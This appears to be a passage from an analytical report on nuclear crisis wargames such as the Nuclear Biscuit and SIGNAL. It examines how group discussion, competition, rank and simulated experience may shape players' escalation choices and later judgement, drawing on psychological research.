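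Immersion does not guarantee restraint. The clearest example is the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation designed by Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a nuclear weapons researcher in Hamburg. It is named after the card that holds a US president's nuclear launch codes. The participant plays the president as early-warning systems report nuclear missiles heading for the United States, though the warning may be false. She has 15 minutes to choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to *15 Minutes to Save the World*, an account by Kütt's institute, IFSH. The simulation ends when a military aide shows her the codes, so she never sees the consequences of her decision.

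Weiner and Kütt collected their data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Most participants launched, but accounts differ on how many. Kütt said that "only very few" had decided not to respond (quoted in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*). Riles puts the share who launched at two-thirds in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, the notes to a podcast interview with Weiner. The two accounts may describe different groups, since the researchers ran one experiment and two separate sets of observations and also demonstrated the simulation to officials. The best source would be the transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews, which Weiner and Kütt deposited in a research archive for release in December 2025 (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025).

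Participants evidently took the experience seriously. Weiner said they wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. She also thinks that people in a crisis fall back on learned language and institutional habits, and so protect military assets before human lives. In *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis*, Weiner (2024) concludes that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally during an incoming strike. A high rate of launching does not establish this by itself, because deterrence rests on a president's readiness to retaliate, but the results do show that people can take a decision seriously and still choose the more violent option.

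### Games compared with surveys

To show that games overstate escalation, a researcher would need to know how the same people would behave in a real nuclear crisis. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so researchers have almost nothing to compare the games with. As a substitute, Reddie and Goldblum gave people a similar problem in a survey.

Researchers used the SIGNAL games to test whether "tailored" nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. These weapons include low-yield warheads and weapons that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Some strategists think they deter attacks because a threat to use them is more believable. Others think smaller bombs tempt leaders to use nuclear weapons when they otherwise wouldn't. In 209 of the games, Green and Purple had only high-yield nuclear weapons. In the other 216, they had tailored ones as well.

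The survey's 208 respondents advised the leader of an imaginary country through three crises. In the first, an adversary planned a military base in a neighbouring state. In the second, an unidentified attacker struck the country's computer networks, and the third involved a nuclear threat. Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked and then rank them. The researchers again varied whether both sides had tailored weapons. The percentages below are converted from their regression coefficients.

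| Measure | High-yield weapons only | Tailored weapons as well |
|---|---|---|
| SIGNAL players with nuclear weapons who used them first | 36% | 37% |
| Survey respondents who recommended nuclear use at all | 33% | more than 60% |
| Survey respondents who ranked nuclear use first | 9% | 15% |

Whether the game looks more warlike than the survey depends on which row of survey answers is used. When only high-yield weapons were available, players struck first about as often as respondents included a nuclear strike anywhere in their advice. When tailored weapons were also available, respondents were far more willing than players. But few respondents made a nuclear strike their top recommendation in either condition. Playing a nuclear card goes further than including a strike in a list, so the top recommendations in the bottom row may be the fairer comparison, and by that measure the game does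 look more escalatory. The tasks differ too much to quantify the gap.

The survey and the game also produced different results on the original question. In the survey, tailored weapons roughly tripled the odds that a respondent would recommend nuclear use, a statistically significant effect. In the game, they raised the odds that a match would turn nuclear by 2 per cent, which is indistinguishable from zero. Leaving out the last round raises that figure to 24 per cent, but this estimate is also too uncertain to count as a finding.

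Part of the difference may come from how the survey and the game were designed. Respondents with tailored weapons had more nuclear options on their list, and choosing any of them counted as nuclear use. They could add one to a recommendation without giving anything up. A SIGNAL player had to spend a token to prepare a card and resources to play it, and faced an opponent with the same weapons. These constraints, though simulated, may have made players more selective than survey respondents, the opposite of what critics of wargames would expect.

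Researchers who run such games reply that they care more about differences between conditions than about absolute rates. If the lack of real consequences makes every team somewhat bolder, a comparison between teams with and without a cyber exploit may still be sound. But this works only when the measured behavior varies between teams. In the first scenario of the International Crisis Wargame, no team used nuclear weapons, so nuclear use could not show whether the exploit had made players bolder. The researchers compared nuclear alerts instead, which were more common among teams with the exploit.

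### Why the results differ

The four bodies of evidence range from officials who would not launch to participants who mostly did, but they do not all measure the same thing.

| Exercise | Players | Alone or in teams | Situation | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold War games studied by Pauly | Senior US officials | Teams | Possible nuclear war | Players decided against launching |
| International Crisis Wargame | Mixed, with many senior professionals | Teams of four to six | Invasion and a nuclear threat | 0% of teams, then 9% |
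| SIGNAL | Mostly online volunteers | Alone | Competition for points | 36–37% of armed players struck first |
| Nuclear Biscuit | Students and policy professionals | Alone | Warning of incoming missiles | Most participants |

The most important difference is whether an attack was already under way. In the Nuclear Biscuit, the country may lose its land-based missiles if the participant waits, so holding back is not the safe choice it often is earlier in a crisis. Launching is retaliation if the attack is real but starts a nuclear war if the warning is false, so how risky her choice is depends on how likely she thinks a false alarm is.

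The same norm can also lead to different choices in the two situations. One player in the International Crisis Wargame thought nuclear weapons were for "second strike only". That player could refuse to launch in Schneider's game and launch within minutes in Weiner and Kütt's without changing principles or appetite for risk.

The options participants are given matter nearly as much. Schneider's teams had sixteen to choose from, including diplomacy, sanctions, special forces and cyberattacks, so they could respond forcefully without using nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Biscuit presented three options, all of them strikes, and participants who wanted something else had to think of it themselves under a deadline. In Weiner's related survey experiment, fewer people launched when the list included an option not to, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans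 Are Shockingly Suggestible*.

A short list of options can produce high support for nuclear weapons even when nobody is under nuclear attack. In a 2017 survey by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, about 56 per cent of Americans approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to save 20,000 US troops, and about 48 per cent approved when the strike would kill two million. The survey in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* offered a similarly short list, and some respondents supported the strike even when the scenario mentioned no American deaths, only political tension and public opposition to the war.

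The Nuclear Biscuit's short list probably reflects its purpose. Its designers worked with Global Zero, a disarmament group that helped fund the project, and wanted people to feel how little time and room a president would have. Real advisers might well present a similar list. If so, the result is better evidence about that procedure than about how eager participants were to use nuclear weapons.

Team decisions also hide individual ones. Suppose that a team of five decides by majority vote, and that each member independently favours a nuclear strike with probability p. The team will strike with probability

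10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If p is 0.24, the result is about 0.09, the rate in Schneider's second scenario, so nearly a quarter of the players could have favoured a strike even though only one team in eleven ordered it. Likewise, if SIGNAL's players had decided in teams of five, a 36 per cent rate of first use would have fallen to about 25 per cent without anyone changing their mind. But real teams talk before they decide, and discussion can cause a choice shift, in which the group moves away from the average of its members' initial views, towards either risk or caution.

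Counting by game rather than by player can make nuclear use look more common. Seventy-three per cent of SIGNAL games turned nuclear, but the same behaviour gives a rate of 36 per cent per nuclear-armed player, because each game had two such players and only one had to start.

The players' backgrounds seem to explain less. Schneider's teams were restrained even though only 16 per cent of their members claimed nuclear expertise, so the officials' experience may not explain the restraint in Pauly's records. In SIGNAL, games with more players who had worked in national security were no less likely to turn nuclear, and were more likely to involve high-yield weapons. Women were less likely than men to strike first. Players who reported some knowledge of nuclear issues also seemed less likely to do so, though the evidence for this was weaker. None of these studies had enough officials and students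 play the same game to show how much background matters.

Overall, the evidence gives little support to the idea that people generally take more risks in games than outside them. Players often held back even when they had nothing to fear, and participants who felt great pressure often didn't hold back. The argument that people take more risks because games lack real consequences is strongest for choices whose dangers a game fails to simulate, such as trusting an untested cyber weapon or letting a computer launch missiles.

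### From conduct in a game to later attitudes

A record of what players did cannot show whether playing changed their views, because a team member who argues for a nuclear strike may have favoured such strikes for years. Schneider and her colleagues surveyed players after each scenario, and Weiner and Kütt interviewed participants after the simulation, so both learned something about the players' reasons. To detect a change, they would also have needed to know those people's views beforehand.

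Players' choices in an exercise may even be a misleading guide to how it changes their attitudes. Richard Burt, a former US arms negotiator, said of the Nuclear Biscuit, "You walk into that simulation and come out a changed person." Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, said that it showed how terrifying such a decision would be and why the world had to prevent the situation from ever arising. If many of the people who launched felt the same way, the simulation produced both aggressive choices and a greater fear of nuclear war in the same participants. However, the project's own website chose these two quotations, and either man may have held similar views before he took part, so they are weak evidence of such an effect.

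Players' actions are more useful as a record of what they had the chance to learn. The officials in Pauly's games practised giving reasons for restraint in front of their peers. A SIGNAL player who launched early could find out that the other side would hit back. But a team that used its cyber exploit in the International Crisis Wargame got no response, so its members may have left still believing that the weapon would have worked, even though the game had not tested this. They could then repeat that belief in a real planning meeting.

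Schneider and her colleagues assigned the exploit at random, so a questionnaire some months later could have tested whether having it had a lasting effect on players' confidence in cyberattacks. If players who had been given the exploit were still more confident than those who had not, the difference would very likely have come from the game. That difference would not show how either group compared with people who had never played.

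## Group discussion, assigned roles and competition

Most wargame players make decisions in teams, in roles the organisers chose, and against another team. This social setting can change their decisions whatever the crisis is about. A player may recommend a blockade because her colleagues persuaded her or because she wants to beat the other team, and the record of the game will look the same either way.

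### How discussion moves a group

In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, tested the common belief that groups are more cautious than individuals, and found that groups took more risks. More than 300 studies followed. Psychologists called the effect the "risky shift", but later dropped the name because some groups became more cautious after discussion.

A choice shift is the difference between a group's decision and the average of what its members favoured before discussion. Group polarisation is the tendency of groups to shift further in the direction their members already leaned. Suppose an escalation ladder has ten rungs, from a diplomatic protest at 1 to a nuclear strike at 10, with a midpoint of 5.5. Five players privately write down the rung they favour, then talk and choose one together.

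| | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private views before discussion | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6.0 |
| Joint decision | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Private views afterwards, if the majority outvoted A and B | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6.0 |
| Private views afterwards, if discussion persuaded people | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7.2 |

The team chose one rung above the average of 6, a choice shift of +1. The average was already on the forceful side of the midpoint, so this is also polarisation. But perhaps nobody changed their mind, since C, D and E wanted 7 from the start and could outvote the others. The last row is the only one in which the discussion has changed what the players themselves think. A team whose members started at 4, 4, 4, 5 and 8 could shift the other way, from an average of 5 to a decision of 4.

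Many of the early experiments used "choice dilemmas". In one, the captain of a football team can make a safe play that ties the match or a risky one that will either win or lose it. Participants state the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the risky play, and a risky shift means that this threshold falls. The 0.90 above which the player in the earlier example escalates is the same kind of threshold.

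Discussion can also change how likely people think success is, and not necessarily in the same direction as their tolerance for risk. The psychologists Madaras and Bem attributed a shift towards pessimism about the odds to discussion correcting people's misinformation. Suppose the lowest chance of success at which a team would escalate falls from 0.90 to 0.80, while its estimate of that chance falls from 0.92 to 0.78. The team would have escalated before the discussion but holds back afterwards, although it now tolerates more risk.

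### Why groups shift, and when they become cautious

One explanation is that members hear persuasive arguments they had not thought of. Suppose each of five players can think of two reasons for a blockade and one against it. If they all have the same objection but different reasons in favour, each will hear eight new arguments for the blockade and none against. The players can become more extreme even if they all listen carefully, because most of the arguments they brought to the discussion favoured the blockade.

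The other main explanation is social comparison. People like to think they have somewhat more of the qualities their group admires, such as nerve or prudence, than other members do. An officer who considers himself firm may take a harder line to stand out once he learns that everyone else at the table is just as firm. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review concluded that both processes operate and that arguments usually have the larger effect.

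People in some teams may take more risks because they share the blame, as an earlier theory held, but that cannot explain why other teams become more cautious.

Discussion usually makes groups more cautious when their members already lean towards caution. By the early 1970s experimenters had some dilemmas that reliably moved groups towards risk and others that reliably moved them towards caution. A team could therefore shift in both directions during one exercise. In the International Crisis Wargame, discussion may have made teams more restrained in the first scenario and more forceful in the second, but testing this would require knowing what each player preferred before the team talked.

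Chicago Booth Review's *Polarization* reports that hundreds of studies in more than a dozen countries have found polarisation, and that it is especially severe among like-minded people. Groups that start out too optimistic become more so. In a crisis game, a team could grow surer that the enemy will back down simply because its members all suspected this at the start.

Discussion can change attitudes as well as decisions. Brauer (1995) cites an experiment in which French students who liked de Gaulle and disliked Americans felt more strongly about both after group discussion. In another, people discussed race with others who shared their views, and the gap between the more and less prejudiced groups widened.

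Some evidence suggests that a choice shift can outlast the session. In an experiment published in 1962, Michael Wallach, Nathan Kogan and Daryl Bem had students discuss choice dilemmas until they agreed, then asked them to decide again in private. Their answers remained riskier than before the discussion, and the shift persisted when some of the men answered again two to six weeks later. However, the students were answering questions they had already discussed, so they may have kept their positions on those questions without becoming bolder about anything else.

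The two main explanations differ on how long a shift should last. A player who has heard eight new arguments for a blockade may still remember them back at her office, while an officer who hardened his line to impress his teammates has less reason to maintain it among colleagues who admire restraint. A follow-up study could help to distinguish the two explanations by recording which arguments players remembered and whom they now worked with.

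### Experiments on foreign-policy decisions

Andrew Semmel and Dean Minix brought this line of research to foreign policy in the 1970s by studying crisis decisions in small groups that included military officers. Including officers was sensible because polarisation depends on a group's initial leaning. If officers lean towards force and students lean away from it, discussion within each group should move the two further apart. Averaging their results would show no effect, and studying only students could give the wrong direction for officers.

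The best recent evidence concerns whether groups correct individuals' errors. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) ran three large experiments on biases that tend to make people favour force: reactive devaluation (thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it), intentionality bias (readily assuming that harm was deliberate), and a preference for gambling when every option involves a loss.

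Groups were just as susceptible to these biases as individuals. Whether a group had a hierarchy or its members decided as equals made no significant difference. More diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones, and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told Harvard Gazette that the work challenges the idea of groups as a "panacea" (*Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call*, 2022).

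This is compatible with the research on polarisation, which measures choice shift, the difference between a group's choice and its members' own choices. A bias of this kind is the difference between responses to two versions of a problem. Suppose that 60 per cent of individuals accept a peace plan when an ally proposes it and 40 per cent accept the same plan from an enemy. If the figures for groups are 50 and 30 per cent, groups are more hawkish than individuals in both cases, but the bias is 20 points for both.

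The third bias probably matters most in a wargame, because a team that has just lost ships makes its next move facing losses. Joshua Kertzer applied the finding to the war in Ukraine. He suggested that Vladimir Putin might accept more military risk because the invasion had gone worse than expected, and that deliberation was unlikely to restrain him. A losing blue cell may likewise talk itself into a gamble. The experiments compared how groups and individuals decide, so they cannot show whether anyone became more hawkish afterwards.

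In 2006, Dominic Johnson and colleagues reported a series of networked wargames in which people played leaders in a dispute. Only the men were overconfident about their chances of success, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. The researchers later worried that these players "may have been trying to win", whereas real leaders would look for the most appropriate policy.

Johnson, McDermott and colleagues therefore tried again without an opponent in *Dead Certain* (2012). They gave 130 men at the University of California, Santa Barbara, nearly all of them students, three crises to resolve as US president: a hijacked airliner, a resurgent Taliban, and a Latin American leader whom a local general wanted to overthrow. The men worked alone at desks and were told there was no right answer. In each crisis they could concede something, negotiate or attack, and they rated from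 0 to 10 how likely their choice was to succeed.

The researchers gave 0 points for each concession, 1 for each negotiation and 2 for each attack, so a man's total aggression ranged from 0 to 6. Scores were significantly higher among men who were more confident, men who were more conservative, and men who favoured the use of force in Iraq and Iran.

The link between confidence and aggression therefore does not require a contest. But it is a correlation, and wanting to attack could make people expect success. The crises were imaginary, so there was no true chance of success to show whether anyone was overconfident. The link with views on Iraq and Iran also shows that some aggressive choices reflect opinions people already held. Johnson and colleagues measured everything in one sitting, so it is unclear whether an exercise can make people more confident and whether any such change lasts.

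*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that they too were overconfident, and that two minutes of training significantly reduced the bias. An organiser could add equally short training to some teams' opening briefing and compare how often trained and untrained teams attack.

### Playing the rival

Someone has to play the enemy in most wargames, and doing so can teach them things that a briefing would not. A red team player who sees blue's bombers disperse has to decide whether an attack is coming. She may also make an offer she considers generous and see blue reject it because it came from red. Experiencing this bias, known as reactive devaluation, might make her slower to dismiss a real offer from an adversary.

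Acting out a conflict seems to predict the real decisions better than thinking about it does. In *Role Thinking* (2011), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong asked students, some of them at a naval postgraduate school, to predict decisions in nine real conflicts by imagining themselves as the protagonists. They were right about a third of the time, little better than the 28 per cent expected from guessing. When groups of novices played the roles and dealt with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60 per cent of the time.

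The improvement may have come more from the interaction than from insight into the characters. Two people who cannot agree will reach deadlock even if they don't understand the governments they represent. Green and Armstrong tested how well the groups' decisions predicted events, and a player could contribute to a correct prediction without changing their opinion of the rival.

Role-play can also produce a caricature. An American player who knows little about China's leaders may fall back on what her own side says about them. If she plays them as reckless, the blue team's players may leave feeling that they have experienced Chinese recklessness, when they have only seen an American's portrayal of it. Specialists, such as the think-tank staff in the congressional game, should do better than a typical lawmaker, but they too may play the opponent their own theories predict.

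How a role is written can encourage either result. A brief that lists only a country's weapons and grievances gives the player little basis for anything but hostility. If the brief also explains what the leaders fear and whom they must satisfy at home, the player has reasons to bargain. After the game, each side could write down why it thinks the other acted as it did and compare answers in the debrief, which would catch some caricatures before the players leave.

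Competition may harden views of the other side. Brauer recounts that in the Robbers Cave experiment, a study of boys at a summer camp, each group's attitudes towards the other became more extreme once the experimenters introduced conflict between them. The boys came to dislike the actual members of the other group. A blue player may become just as irritated with the colleagues playing red without thinking worse of the country they represent. Researchers studying whether attitudes persist after a game should therefore ask about the colleagues and the country separately.

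*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews research on groupthink, the pursuit of agreement at the expense of critical thought. One of the studies compared what leaders said in historical cases of groupthink with what they said in better decisions. In the groupthink cases, they discussed policy more simplistically and praised their own side more, but were no harsher about their opponents. A team with an inflated view of itself may still become overconfident, which could be as dangerous as hatred of an opponent when the team is deciding whether to escalate.

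None of these studies shows that playing a rival in a wargame changes a person's view of that rival months later. A good test would assign people at random to red or blue in the same game and later ask them to predict the rival's behaviour in a new crisis.

### The wish to win

Teams come to want to win even when nobody keeps score. They have a name, a room and an opponent, and after a day or two they have also put effort into a plan. Organisers can strengthen this desire with points or a written objective, including in exercises about AI.

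The escalation rule described earlier shows how much difference this can make. It counted holding back as 0, but a competitive player may feel that holding back means losing to the other team. Call that loss S. She now escalates when

pG − (1 − p)λL > −λS,

or p > λ(L − S)/(G + λL).

With the earlier values of 10 for G, 45 for L and 2 for λ, a loss of face worth 5 lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80. The player who put the chance of the opponent backing down at 0.85 will now escalate. Her beliefs about the opponent and her aversion to loss haven't changed, but she now also wants to avoid losing face to the other team.

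This part of her motive should disappear when the game ends, because S was part of the game. Some of it might survive if she meets the same rivals every year, or if her service treats the result as a test of its doctrine. If a bold move won, she might also remember it as proof that boldness works. Competition would then have changed her estimate of p, and she could carry that estimate into office. Johnson and colleagues suggested that the wish to win might explain what players did, but did not test whether it persisted.

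*Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* reports a recent large randomised trial in which men received either testosterone or a placebo. The hormone had no detectable effect on their aversion to risk or loss, or on their willingness to compete. This gives little support to the popular idea that testosterone explains competitive risk-taking. A single dose is not the same as three days on a wargame team, but the trial gives no reason to think that a surge of testosterone would make players reckless.

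### Rank and dissent

Rank can override the effects of discussion. Suppose that player A in the ladder example, who favoured rung 3, is a general and the others are majors. If they defer to her, the team chooses rung 3, three rungs below its average, and looks cautious. If the general had been the most aggressive member, the same deference would have made the team look warlike. In either case, the majors' private views may not have changed.

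When people stay silent, the rest of the group also hears fewer arguments. A major who has noticed that the blockade plan lacks tankers may not mention it once the general has praised the plan, and the others may then take his silence for agreement. Irving Janis, who developed the idea of groupthink, counted a leader's lack of impartiality among its causes, along with cohesion, isolation, unmethodical procedures, similar members and high stress. A wargame can reproduce most of these conditions within hours. The finding that hierarchy made no significant difference to hawkish biases is only partly reassuring, because a leader appointed for an experiment has no power over the other participants' promotions.

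The highest-ranking person in a group does not always know the most. Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, examines how the balance of experience between leaders and advisers affects decisions in war, and notes that experience can have good and bad psychological effects. An exercise may reverse the usual balance by casting a junior analyst as president and a retired ambassador as her aide. The analyst has the formal power but may still do whatever the ambassador suggests.

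More dissent does not always improve decisions. *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision Making* describes a scale with groupthink at one end and "polythink", in which a group is too divided to act coherently, at the other. Good decisions tend to come from near the middle. Hermann, in *Resolve, Accept or Avoid*, observes that members of political groups often disagree about how to handle a problem, and models how they deal with the disagreement. If a team avoids an argument by adopting a vague plan, its members may leave with their original views, and a researcher who reads the plan will wrongly infer that they agreed.

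If players wrote down their preferences before anyone spoke, and again in private afterwards, researchers could see whether junior players had changed their minds or only kept quiet. Because teammates influence one another, researchers cannot treat five teammates' answers as five independent results. The research described here does not establish whether deferring to a superior in an exercise makes people more deferential later. Officers might speak up sooner in a real crisis if they had seen a general welcome an objection, or stay silent if they had seen a colleague humiliated.

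## How simulated experience could change later judgement

Almost nobody who plays a nuclear crisis game has lived through a nuclear crisis. If a real one begins, the simulated one may be the only case a former player can remember, and she may draw on it without recalling that it was fictional. Psychologists have described several ways such a memory could alter her judgement. Most of the evidence comes from people who sampled lotteries, invested small sums or raced cars on a screen, so its relevance depends on how closely their behaviour resembles that of an official in a crisis.

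### Reading the odds and living them

People tend to give a rare outcome of a gamble too much weight when they read its probability, such as a 5 per cent chance, and too little when they learn the odds by trying the gamble a few times. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) studied 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half of them read the odds of two options on a screen. The others saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see its outcomes before choosing one for real money. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36 per cent took the gamble, compared with 72 per cent of those who had pressed the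 buttons. Across six problems, the average gap between the groups was 36 percentage points.

"Weight" here means how much a possible outcome influences people's choices, and they may still state its probability correctly if asked. Researchers whose questionnaire covered only how likely former players thought a disaster was could therefore miss a change in how much that possibility influenced them.

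Small samples explain much of the gap. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times, and 78 per cent of students saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected gambled, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Students also gave more weight to recent results. The second half of their draws predicted 75 per cent of their choices, compared with 59 per cent for the first half. Rare events are unlikely to be among the last few outcomes a person saw, so even people with a lot of experience may neglect them.

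Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected in 2006 that this might be only sampling error, meaning that the students responded sensibly to samples that happened to contain few rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events even when sampling error is accounted for. Telling players the true odds should correct sampling error, but it may not stop them underweighting rare events. People who know the odds and then choose repeatedly, seeing the result each time, at first prefer a certain loss of 1 to a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, but switch to the gamble within five rounds. Barron, Leider and Stack found in 2008 that people are more likely to ignore a warning after a run of safe outcomes. A warning saved for the debrief may therefore come too late.

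### Ten games and a 2 per cent disaster

Suppose a certain kind of crisis ends in disaster 2 per cent of the time, and a game reproduces this rate. Someone who plays the game ten times has about an 82 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰) of never seeing a disaster. The table compares this player with one whose game is designed to end in disaster half the time.

| Disasters seen in ten games | Rate the player has seen | Share of players if the chance is 2% | Share of players if the chance is 50% |
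|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 81.7% | 0.1% |
| One | 10% | 16.7% | 1.0% |
| Two or more | 20% or higher | 1.6% | 98.9% |

If the true rate of disaster is 2 per cent, no player can see that rate in ten games, because the only possible results are 0, 10, 20 per cent and so on. Most players see no disasters, and about one in six sees one, which is five times the true rate. The average across all players is still 2 per cent, so a researcher who looked only at the average would think the players had learned the correct rate. A player would need 35 games for a better than even chance of seeing at least one disaster, and 149 for a 95 per cent chance.

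Designers usually want something to go wrong in a game. If they set the chance of disaster at one half, 99 per cent of players will see disasters at ten or more times the true rate, and further games will bring the rate they see closer to 50 per cent.

A careful player would not assume that either record showed the true risk. Under Laplace's rule of succession, someone who had no prior view and had seen ten safe games should put the chance of disaster in the next one at 1 in 12. A player who knew that the designer had chosen the rate of disasters for dramatic effect should ignore the record altogether. People seem to be bad at making such corrections. Hertwig and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged how variable something was from a few examples, without allowing for how few they had seen.

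We cannot calculate whether a real wargame leads players to underestimate or overestimate the risk of disaster, because no one knows whether a confrontation between nuclear powers has a 2 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of ending in one. Most senior officials also play only once or twice, and the disaster rate they see in a single game can only be zero or 100 per cent.

### Investors who practise first

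Financial advisers face a similar problem, because a customer who has only read about a fund's risks may not understand them. Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013), in *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays*, compared four ways of explaining a risky fund: figures, a graph, random draws of possible returns, and a "risk tool" that combined the other three. People who used the tool put more of their money in the risky fund.

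Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2014), in *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience*, tested whether simulating returns changed people's investment choices. In their main experiment, 105 students in Zurich read about five products, ranging from a guaranteed return of 3.6 per cent to an unprotected stock index, and chose one. They then drew 130 simulated yearly returns and chose again. This time 35 per cent picked a riskier product and 16 per cent a safer one. When other students used the simulator first and read the description second, their choices did not shift systematically in either direction, so choosing a second time does not by itself explain the first group's shift towards risk.

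The simulator seems to have worked mainly by changing how students perceived risk. The median estimate of the chance of losing money in a year fell from 35 per cent to 25 per cent, close to the true figure of 23 per cent. But the median estimate of the chance of losing more than 20 per cent also fell, from 10 per cent, which was about right, to 5 per cent, roughly half the true figure. Individual answers were closer to the truth on average, because fewer people were far off, but the typical student now underestimated the chance of a severe loss. A wargame player who similarly became better at judging ordinary setbacks but began to underestimate the chance of catastrophe would be a more dangerous adviser.

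The effect on investment may also be fragile. When other researchers repeated Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley's comparison in four experiments with 3,804 people, the risk tool did not increase investment. In one experiment, the stock had a 2 per cent chance in each round of losing about 70 per cent of its value. People who had already played 20 rounds put 48 per cent of their money in it, compared with 52 per cent among newcomers. About two-thirds of the experienced players would have met no crash in 20 rounds, so the description-experience gap would suggest that experienced players should invest more than newcomers. Those who did meet a crash may have become cautious enough to lower the average. The most cautious investors had both played and read a full description of the odds, which suggests that written odds can still help.

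In *How persistent are the effects of experience sampling on investor behavior?*, Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2019) let people adjust their investments over many simulated trading days. As before, people who had used the simulator made different first decisions from those who had only read a description. The difference did not last, probably because the second group caught up after seeing several rounds of returns.

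Officials would have no such chance to catch up or be corrected. A false belief about how an adversary responds to an ultimatum could survive for decades if nobody issues one. The Zurich simulator also drew on 20 years of actual stock returns, so students who came closer to its odds came closer to the truth, but the odds in a nuclear wargame, like the effects of bombing in the Sigma games, reflect only what the organisers believe.

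### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin showed in 2012 that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The experiments concerned hazards such as hurricanes and deep-water drilling, and the pattern held among people with different levels of expertise.

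Wargames often produce near misses. Suppose a blue team sends an ultimatum, and the control team decides that war will follow if a die lands on 1 or 2. It lands on 3, and the enemy withdraws. If the controllers announce only the withdrawal, the players will probably conclude that firmness worked. The controllers can instead show them that luck played a part by explaining that there was a one-in-three chance of war.

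A game can show the role of luck more clearly than a real crisis can. Historians may argue for decades about how close a real crisis came to war, but a control team that used dice knows the odds it set. It can also roll the die ten more times in the debrief, so that players see the same decisions sometimes lead to war. Players would learn to distrust a single good result, but they would not learn how dangerous ultimatums really are, because the control team chose the odds.

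### Vividness and ease of recall

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1973 that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. A player who has watched her own decision destroy a city in a simulation should find nuclear war easier to picture afterwards, and may therefore think it more likely. If she instead remembers an enemy's surrender most vividly, she should come to expect surrenders, even if other outcomes were more common.

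Perla and McGrady illustrate the power of a vivid account with a story about President Clinton. *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's novel about biological terrorism, alarmed Clinton so much that he asked intelligence experts whether it was credible. At about the same time, in March 1998, the White House ran a wargame on the subject. Clinton called a special cabinet meeting in April and then asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. The novel apparently affected him more than his official briefings had, but the story cannot show how much the wargame added or whether he would have asked for the money anyway.

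A laboratory experiment by Steven Sherman and colleagues in 1985 suggests that an exercise can also make a danger seem less likely. They asked students to imagine catching a disease. Doing so made the students think they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. A game that asks officials to imagine a catastrophe but gives them little to picture could leave them less worried than before.

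Experiencing a shock can make people more cautious. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that people who live through a simulated market shock take less risk than people who see the same shock on a graph. This is compatible with the description-experience gap, because the gap mostly concerns people who have experienced the rare event too seldom or not at all. In the ten-game example, the 82 per cent who never saw a disaster could become too relaxed, and the rest too fearful. A player who becomes more afraid of being attacked may favour attacking first, as in the earlier example of the pre-emptive strike.

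Perla and McGrady want designers to build games around consequences instead of probabilities, since officials dismiss unlikely events too readily. This should help players grasp how bad a disaster would be, but it gives them no reason to revise their view of how likely it is. They may still come to think it more likely, because people tend to judge events that come to mind easily as more probable (the availability heuristic).

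### Desensitisation and mastery

Critics of wargames often argue that they desensitise players to mass death, meaning that repeated exposure weakens players' emotional response to it. In a 2007 experiment by Carnagey, Anderson and Bushman, people who had just played a violent video game showed weaker heart-rate and skin responses to footage of real violence than people who had played a non-violent one. The experiment measured these responses within minutes of play and did not test decisions about using force.

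Racing games provide a closer test because researchers have looked at what players do afterwards. In *The Racing-Game Effect* (2009), Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues had people play for 20 or 30 minutes, then watch films of dangerous traffic situations, such as an attempt to overtake, and press a key when they would abandon the manoeuvre. In one experiment, 55 people each played a street-racing game that rewarded crashes and driving on the pavement, a Formula 1 game that rewarded fast, accurate driving, or a game without cars. The street racers waited an average of 6.95 seconds before pressing the key, compared with 5.88 for the Formula 1 players and 6.06 for the others.

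The Formula 1 group did not wait longer, so getting used to speed and danger is unlikely to explain why the street-racing group did. The street racers also described themselves as more reckless drivers, and Fischer and colleagues think this change in self-image explains much of the effect. In another experiment, people who played the street-racing game took more risks afterwards, but people who only watched it did not. By analogy, a wargame player who ordered a strike might come to see herself as someone who orders strikes, while an observer would not.

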